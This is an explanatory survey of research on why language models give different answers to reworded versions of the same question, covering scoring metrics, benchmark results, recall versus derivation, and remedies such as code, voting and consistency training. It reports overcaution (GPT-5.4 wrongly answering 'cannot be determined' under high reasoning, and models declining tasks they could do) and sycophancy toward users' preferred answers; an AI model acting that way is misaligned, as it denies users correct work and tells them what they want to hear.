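|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100! | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 137! | 33 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
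| 100! in base 12 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| 124! | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

We can score these answers in at least four ways:

- Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Here it is 9 out of 20, or 45%.
- Agreement is the share of families in which the model gives the same answer to every version. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- All-forms accuracy is the share of families in which every answer is correct. Only 100! qualifies, so it is 25%.
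- At-least-one-form accuracy is the share of families with at least one correct answer, which is 75%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The model answers 32 for 137! every time, which is wrong. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. The model gets two of the four questions right in both version 1 and version 3, but in version 3 it gets the base-12 question wrong and the one about 124! right, the reverse of version 1.

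All-forms accuracy falls and at-least-one-form accuracy rises as families get larger, so these scores aren't directly comparable between studies with different family sizes. If a model gets each version right 95% of the time and its errors are random, it will get every version right in 77% of families of five and 63% of families of nine. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets at least one version right in 97% of families of five.

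### Thirteen models on reworded questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. SimpleQA has short questions with one answer, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

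GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, about eight per question on GSM8K. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini check that the rest kept the original meaning. A second, smaller model checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. The 13 models answered with deterministic decoding, which removes random sampling but not the rounding effects that Thinking Machines found at temperature 0.

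Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But the result changed for up to 23% of questions when the researchers used the most common result across all versions instead of the result for the original wording. Up to 47% of families contained conflicting results. Both maximums came from small Qwen models. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

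| Benchmark | Original wording correct | Average over all versions | Every version correct | Most common result differed from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

On the two factual benchmarks, a result could change without the model gaining or losing a correct answer, because the researchers also counted "not attempted" as a result. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote, yet the result changed for 23.1% of the questions, or 89 out of 385 when calculated from the published rates. The model lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, and the other 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and no attempt. The mathematics benchmarks had no "not attempted" category. On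 MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B lost 18 correct answers and gained 12, which together make up 23% of its questions.

Longer reasoning helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. A long chain of thought raised Qwen3-32B's all-forms accuracy from 76.7% to 93.6% on MATH-500, but only from 67.9% to 71.1% on GSM8K.

### Faulty rewordings

Surprisingly, all-forms accuracy is lower on the school problems in GSM8K than on competition mathematics. Faulty rewordings may explain this. People who checked a sample of the rewordings agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, about half of the GSM8K families would contain at least one faulty version. A faulty version won't always change the answer, but a single failure is enough to lower all-forms accuracy.

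Two other results suggest the same thing. All 13 models, strong and weak alike, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K. And when Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, agreement with people rose to about 97.7% and the stronger models became more stable. The share of GSM8K questions with a changed result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at just under 13% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers report that a substantial gap remained between the best and worst cases even with the stricter check, so faulty rewordings don't explain everything.

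The published GSM8K figures are also inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues report conflicting results in 15% of GPT-4.1's families. But if the model got 94.0% of the originals right and only 70.0% of families entirely right, at least 24% of families must contain both correct and wrong answers. The reported 15% is probably too low, although some of the conflicts will come from faulty rewordings.

### Having the model reword the question itself

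Models that failed on the original wording of a question often got at least one other version right. Counting those questions as correct would have added about 30 percentage points to a model's score on some benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues infer that models have knowledge they can't reliably use. To make it more accessible, they prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer. The model did not answer each paraphrase separately or take a vote.

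On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points for six of seven models and fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o. Wrong answers also rose for the same six models, which makes the gains look less useful.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
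| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |

The main effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-8B was that they declined to answer much less often. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. The method worked best for GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. A majority vote over the researchers' own rewordings wouldn't have helped GPT-4.1 much either, scoring 38.4% on SimpleQA compared with 38.3% for the original wording.

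Another option is to change the model instead of the prompt. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models on reworded multiple-choice questions and reported that the models' answers became more consistent.

### Logical rewrites

Rewording can leave the logic of a question alone or rearrange it. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, separated the two with 350 families of five questions, which they put to five models in April 2026. In one family, the original question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other versions change it as follows:

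- The contrapositive turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P", so the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- The double negation asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- The passive version asks "Is the ground made wet?"
- The negation flip asks "Is the ground not wet?", which reverses the correct answer from yes to no.

Negation flips the correct answer, so a model that gave the same answer to all five versions would get at least one wrong. Gu and Chen therefore measure consistency by all-forms accuracy, the share of families in which a model gets all five answers right. Each of the last three columns of the table gives the share of families in which a model got both the original and that column's version right.

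| Model | Original correct | Every version correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
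| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

No model's accuracy fell much on the passive versions. Contrapositives and double negations accounted for most of GPT-5.4-mini's drop in accuracy, and turning on its reasoning setting reversed much of that drop. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt raised its all-forms accuracy by only 1.4 points.

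GPT-5.4 got 303 of the 350 families right both with and without high reasoning, but not the same 303. High reasoning raised its all-forms accuracy from 50% to 94% on questions with several stacked negations, and lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to five of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. With high reasoning, it gave that answer 119 times, and every one was wrong according to the answer key. On the remaining questions, high reasoning raised all-forms accuracy from 85.7% to 97.7%.

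Gu and Chen describe this as too much caution, but some of it might come from reading the words more strictly. In ordinary speech, "all the students passed" implies that some students did, but in modern formal logic it doesn't, because there may have been no students. If some of the questions depend on inferring "some" from "all", "cannot be determined" would be a defensible answer to them.

The rewrites also differ in difficulty. The contrapositive takes an extra step because the model has to reason backwards from the fact that it is raining. People stumble over double negations too, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Some of the failures may therefore be ordinary reasoning errors on harder questions, even though the correct answers are logically linked.

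### Why the findings on simple rewording differ

The results of three studies conflict less than they seem to. Gu and Chen found that simple rewording hardly matters, while Faghih and colleagues found that it changes many answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports an average loss of seven points on MMLU, with losses of 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

How often answers change depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. The logic questions are easy, and every model got at least 92% of the originals right. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got 94% of the originals right, and majority voting changed only 3.1% of its results, and fewer with the stricter check. The large effects appear on questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, such as SimpleQA for GPT-4.1, and in very small models. When a model gives one answer only slightly more probability than another, a change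 in the input can easily switch its answer.

The logic benchmark's passive figure also depends on only one rewording per family, while Faghih and colleagues' all-forms accuracy depends on the original and about eight rewordings. A model with the same small chance of failing on each wording therefore has many more chances to fail in their study. Their average accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, fell by 0.9 to 4.3 points for GPT-4.1.

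The seven-point loss on MMLU is the least reliable of the three results because of the problems with that study described earlier, and the losses in law and ethics come from small parts of a 100-question test. For the stronger models in these studies, the best estimate is that rewording a question without changing its meaning alters a few per cent of results on questions that are easy for them, and perhaps one in seven on obscure facts.

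### Newer models on easy questions

None of those studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, but a Google benchmark published on 24 November 2026 does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one starting question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout, so the questions in a family are closely related but are not strict rewordings of each other.

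The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variations, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of questions answered correctly at least once was 80 points higher than the share answered correctly every time.

For the top models, random slips could account for a gap of this size. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, even if it has no special trouble with variations. The scores also understate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most errors may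 have more to do with reading the picture than with the wording. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

### Yes-or-no wording

The wording of a yes-or-no question can also suggest which answer the user would like. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested several open and commercial models with four kinds of rewording: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with their opposites, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, and adding a stronger phrase that does so. Many models said yes more often when the question sought agreement. Opposites caused particular trouble, which is consistent with the difficulty with negation in the logic benchmark. If "Is the value higher?" becomes "Is the value lower?", the model has to recognise the new word and reverse its answer.

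Agreement-seeking phrases affect newer models differently from older ones. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models released over about four years, up to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It asked about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. They agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time and with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time.

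Adding "right?" made GPT-3.5-Turbo four points more likely to agree, but made GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely. Newer models can still be swayed by what the user wants to hear. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. The effect of "right?" also depends on the neutral question. When the prompt gave both cats' names before asking, "right?" lowered agreement by only 1.4 points on average.

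Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so agreement above 50% means that models sometimes endorsed both. This resembles the models that answered yes to both halves of a comparison, but "maybe?" makes it less contradictory, because either name might be the better one. The questions also had no correct answers, which may make models easier to sway than on a technical question. The study is better evidence that wording still affects the newest models than of how often it makes them wrong.

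### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Questions can be related without being equivalent. For example, someone who can define a slant rhyme should also be able to recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to test whether this holds for seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B.

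The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example under some constraint, 40% of those that asked it to edit an example, and about 28% of those that asked whether something was an example. The published failure rate for this last task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 1. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

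Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people don't fail in this way, because someone who can define a concept clearly has nearly always understood it. They support this with examples of mistakes that look absurd, but they didn't give people the same test. Some of the items needed judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, and a student might well define the bias correctly and still misjudge the post. Defining a concept and applying it are also different tasks, so doing the first and failing the second isn't the same as giving two answers to one question.

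A second test in the same paper measures self-contradiction more directly. The researchers asked a model for an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own output and asked whether it was an example of the concept. If the two answers don't match, the model has contradicted itself whatever the right answer is, so the difficulty of the items explains less of the inconsistency. After we undo the same doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and between 1% and 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model added for this test.

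## How far recall and derivation together explain the inconsistency

When a model gives two answers to the same question, it may have recalled one and derived the other. The argument that this causes inconsistency goes like this:

1. The wording of a question affects whether a model recalls a stored answer to it.
2. Recall and derivation can produce different answers to the same question.
3. So changing the wording can change the answer.

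The premises imply that recall and derivation together can produce inconsistent answers, but not how often they do. That depends on how strongly wording affects recall and how often recall and derivation give different answers.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model's recalled answers are always right and its derived answers are right 80% of the time. The model recalls the answers to 90% of questions in their familiar wording and 30% in each of four rewordings, and derives the rest. Its accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98% in the familiar wording and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% in each rewording. If success on one version is independent of success on the others, the model gets all five versions right for 0.98 × 0.86⁴, or about 54%, of questions.

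| Model | Familiar wording | Each rewording | Average | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls and derives | 98% | 86% | 88.4% | 54% |
| Only derives, right 88.4% of the time | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 54% |
| Only derives, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |

A model that never recalls anything, but has the same average accuracy, also gets every version right about 54% of the time. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that a model mixes recall and derivation. The last row shows that recall can even make a model more consistent. If the first model had nothing to recall, it would get every version right 33% of the time.

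The 54% figure depends heavily on assuming independence. If the model can instead either always or never derive the answer to a given question, and the same 30% of questions trigger recall in every rewording, accuracy for each wording stays the same but all-forms accuracy rises to 86%. Under these assumptions, the model gets the familiar version right and all four rewordings wrong in 12% of families, and the switch from recall to derivation causes all of the inconsistency.

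Scoring higher on the familiar wording of a question is one sign that a model mixes recall with derivation. The invented model scores 9.6 points higher on the familiar wording than on average. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 had an advantage of only 0.9 to 4.3 points on the original wording, and faulty rewordings probably account for some of that. Another sign is an error that matches a remembered answer, as when a model gives 24, the base 10 answer, as the number of zeros at the end of 100! in base 12.

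### Whether wording affects recall

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers first gave each model the source text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. If the model succeeded, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked four questions without the text. Two asked for the fact in its original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?).

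Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. A model with a random 10% chance of failing any given test or question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to fail to recall 34%.

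The failures were more common for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

One of the study's results counts against the first premise. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference, in any of 104 tests, between scores on questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and scores on more natural versions. If familiar phrasing strongly triggered recall, some difference should have appeared. However, they compared score distributions, so gains on some facts could have cancelled out losses on others, as happened with Qwen3-1.7B on reworded questions.

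Changing a name has a clearer effect. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names collected from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from one title to another. The older model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor".

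Different spellings rarely changed the result, but aliases and abbreviations often did. In a preliminary test with another dataset, Pythia-12B was right with one name and wrong with the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The published counts imply that it was right with the article's title in about 2,800 of these pairs and with the alternative name in 608. The worked example predicts this kind of advantage for familiar wording.

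When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same person or thing, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. Some of the failures may therefore come from not recognising a name such as Jack Back, rather than from failing to recall a fact about a known person. But accuracy rose both with how often the particular name appeared in the training data and with how often the person or thing appeared under any name, so the models had not simply stored a separate fact for each name.

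Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, which was the order used in training, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name.

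A similar gap appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the prompt stated it, so this isn't a failure of logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the problem to the order of words in training, and reports that training on both orders largely removes it. The gap was much smaller in Calderon and colleagues' newer study, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed the difference from nine points to two. Reverse questions were also no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list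 of answers, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer.

The first premise therefore holds for changes of name and direction, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary rewording, which usually keeps the name and direction the same. A reworded technical question can fall into either group. Asking how many zeros 100! ends with in a slightly different sentence probably makes little difference to recall, but asking for the exponent of the largest power of 10 that divides 100! removes most of the familiar words.

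### Whether recall and derivation disagree

The altered riddles and the experiments with planted memories support the second premise, since both show that a remembered answer can override the one that the question or the written reasoning leads to. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) come close to testing both premises together. They told 31 models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. A model could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London).

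They then kept the false statement and changed only how the question was put. In one version it was an ordinary question, and in another it was a sentence for the model to finish, beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between these two versions for Qwen3-14B. (The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as 80 points.)

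Wording can therefore decide whether a model uses its memory or the text in the prompt. But copying "London" from the previous sentence is hardly derivation, and ordinary questions don't contain a false answer. The 95-point figure is also the largest that Fouilhé and colleagues found, so it doesn't show how strong the effect usually is.

### Whether more memorisation means more inconsistency

If recall causes inconsistency, a model that has memorised more should be more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Ruan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and saved it after three passes through the data and again after ten. The two versions scored about the same on GSM8K, at 75.6% and 76.4%. But the later version assigned far lower probability to the standard solutions to the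 test problems. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it had become closely fitted to the solutions in its training data.

They then added harmless opening phrases, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together and find a clear solution." Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the earlier version and 4.0 points for the later one.

This is the most direct evidence that memorisation increases sensitivity, because the two versions share a base model and training data. But the extra loss is only 2.5 points and comes from a single pair of models. The later version had memorised solutions to training problems, not the answers to the test, so the opening phrases may have disturbed a memorised way of starting a solution rather than failed to trigger a stored answer.

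Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They conclude that GPT-4o's ability to solve coding problems comes from memorisation rather than reasoning. They tested it on 1,191 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Among the medium and hard problems, it did worse on newer ones, which were less likely to be in its training data. They then replaced one important word with a synonym in each of 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved. It solved 93% of the new versions, and about 91% when they replaced two or three words.

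The newer problems may be harder than older ones with the same label. The synonym test has a more basic weakness. The researchers selected problems GPT-4o had solved once and don't report running the original wording again, so some of the failures may be chance. The published counts imply losses of roughly 5% on easy problems and 15% on hard ones, as we would expect from unreliable derivation. GPT-4o also still solved nine problems in ten after three of the main words had changed, which is hard to explain if it relied on memorised wording.

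In a third study, *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested whether models can accurately judge which tasks they can do. They had four models write technical tasks that each model judged feasible for itself, then altered each task in three ways and asked the same model whether it could do the new versions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each called 79% of the altered versions infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur argue that the models' confidence had come from memorised solutions.

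There are simpler explanations. The prompt asked for tasks just within the model's ability, so even a slight change could make one too hard, and these changes were more than slight. Another model replaced the technical terms, a program translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a script changed the numbers by about 15%. The researchers checked only a tenth of the results by hand, so some of the tasks may have been impossible. A cautious model might also refuse a task it could do. The study measures which tasks models attempted, and its link to recall is mostly conjecture.

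### Causes that need no stored answer

Unreliable derivation alone is the main rival explanation, and it is hard to distinguish from a mixture of recall and derivation. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes that when an experiment changes one feature of a prompt, the effect should be larger than the variation from either asking the same question again or ordinary paraphrasing. By this standard, evidence of recall would require that moving from a familiar wording to an unfamiliar one lowers accuracy more than moving between two unfamiliar wordings. Few rewording studies include that comparison.

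Random sampling sometimes explains little of the inconsistency. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score progress on a task from a series of images. The average standard deviation was 0.09 when the researchers repeated a prompt and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) argues that any disagreement between paraphrases at temperature 0 must come from the model's internal processing. That's right apart from rounding, but it doesn't show that recall is involved. A new wording can change the first step of a derivation, and the model may make a mistake on one path that it avoids on the other.

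Even the layout of a prompt can have this effect. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, put each question in eight formats that used the same words but varied the spacing and capitals around labels such as "Question:". When the models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, answers differed between formats for 13% of problems with GPT-4o and 75% with Llama 3.1 8B. Three people took a similar test with true-or-false questions, and two of them almost never changed their answers. The third changed answers on 16% of questions when the format varied and 24% when it stayed the same, so the format was probably not the cause.

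Kang and colleagues found that a probe could identify the prompt format from Llama 3.1 8B's activations with more than 99% accuracy. Formats that differed more produced more distant activations, most clearly in the middle layers, and the model was less likely to give the same answer when the activations were further apart. The rank correlation between distance and agreement ranged from −0.31 to −0.64, depending on the task. These are only correlations, and an extra space could in principle affect recall as well as derivation. But answers also changed more often when the model was less confident, which fits a simpler account in which small changes in the input change the answer when the model was already close to choosing a different one.

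Recall plays even less of a part in other causes of inconsistency. The questions in the logic benchmark supplied the rules, so the models' trouble with negation was a failure of derivation. Phrases that sought agreement changed answers even to questions with no correct answer to store. GPT-5.4 became more overcautious when it reasoned for longer, so a stored answer is an unlikely cause. When a rewording is ambiguous or changes the meaning, a different answer may not be a mistake.

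A mixture of recall and derivation can explain inconsistency only where a model can use both. An obscure fact usually can't be derived, so a model that fails to recall it has to guess or decline to answer. A newly generated logic puzzle has no stored answer to recall. Both methods are available for famous riddles and for published problems in mathematics, science and programming. There is good evidence that remembered answers interfere on riddles, at least when models answer quickly. The evidence is much weaker for mathematics, because familiar wording gives only a small advantage and wrong answers to altered problems seldom match the original answers. On present evidence, mistakes in derivation probably account for more of the inconsistency on technical questions than switching between recall and derivation does.

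### More reasoning

Written reasoning can help a model recall facts as well as derive answers, so a model that becomes more consistent when it writes out its reasoning may still be recalling. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple factual questions with reasoning turned on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2%. A single copy helped less, so the model seems to have used the extra tokens for computation that it didn't write out.

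The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had written, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. With reasoning turned off, the model still recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right. However, models sometimes invent the related facts, and chains of thought containing invented facts were more likely to end in wrong answers.

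Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason their best on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to retrieve stored facts more reliably.

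More reasoning can therefore correct failures of recall and some hasty mistakes, but not a missing fact or a misread question. It can also add inconsistency, since a longer answer has more steps that could contain an error. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy barely changed, at about 75%, but the share of questions where the format affected its answer rose from 10% to 25%. For GPT-4o, that share rose only from 7% to 8%.

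### Running code

A model that can run code can use a program to do the calculation. To count the zeros at the end of 137!, it might write a program that counts the factors of 5. If the model writes the same program each time, the result is always 33, however the user phrases the question.

Using code to carry out the derivation removes slips in execution, which could help a lot. If code corrected three-quarters of the derivation errors in the worked example, derived answers would be right 95% of the time and all-forms accuracy would rise from 54% to 86%. The model would still switch between recall and derivation as often as before, but the recalled and derived answers would seldom disagree.

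Code cannot correct a misreading or a bad choice of method. If the model counts 5s for a question about base 12, the program will repeat the mistake on every run. Writing a program also doesn't guarantee that the model derives the answer, since some of the programs in Adikari and Herath's tests just contained a remembered one. Testers can check for this by running the same program with a different number.

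### Voting across rewordings

Another approach is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This works when errors are scattered. In the first version of the worked example, where success on each wording is independent, a majority vote over the five versions would be right about 99% of the time. In the second version, where the model can never derive the answers to certain questions, voting could lower accuracy. The model recalls the right answer to these questions in the familiar wording, but the four rewordings produce wrong answers that can outvote it. If those wrong answers agree, accuracy falls from 98% with the familiar wording to 86% with the vote.

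Results from voting over repeated samples of one prompt are consistent with this explanation. Kang and colleagues took ten samples for each format and used the most common answer. On GSM8K, with written reasoning and no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 54% to 74%, and the share of problems whose answer varied across formats fell from 75% to 52%. Without written reasoning, voting helped little and sometimes made the model less consistent. This suggests that voting mainly removes scattered mistakes in the written steps. It cannot supply a fact that the model never recalls, and for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, voting across rewordings brought almost no improvement.

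### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to respond the same way to equivalent prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as signs of which answer the user would like. The method suits prompts with such signs because the model's response to the same prompt without them can serve as the training target, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

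The same convenience is a drawback when the first response is wrong. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) presents a training method for systems that look up documents before answering. It rewards each response for resembling the model's responses to other paraphrases of the question. Developers can add a reward for accuracy, but the method also runs without one. In that case, a model that wrongly says 137! ends in 32 zeros, however the question is phrased, would earn the highest reward for consistency.

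Such training may also fail to carry over to new cases. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all eight of their question formats, which often made it more consistent on new questions in those formats. But when they put familiar questions into 32 new formats, the share answered inconsistently rose from 18% to 21%, even though accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning models on consistent reasoning about sets of rules carried over poorly to new scenarios. The researchers turned instead to reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency.

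If memorised answers caused most of the inconsistency, reducing memorisation should be an especially good remedy. Training that suppresses such answers has so far brought little improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues had more success by averaging the weight changes from fine-tuning after three and ten passes through the training data. The combined model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and an average of 61.4% on six other sets of problems, better than either version alone. These results show higher accuracy, but only a test on families of reworded questions could show whether the model also became more consistent.
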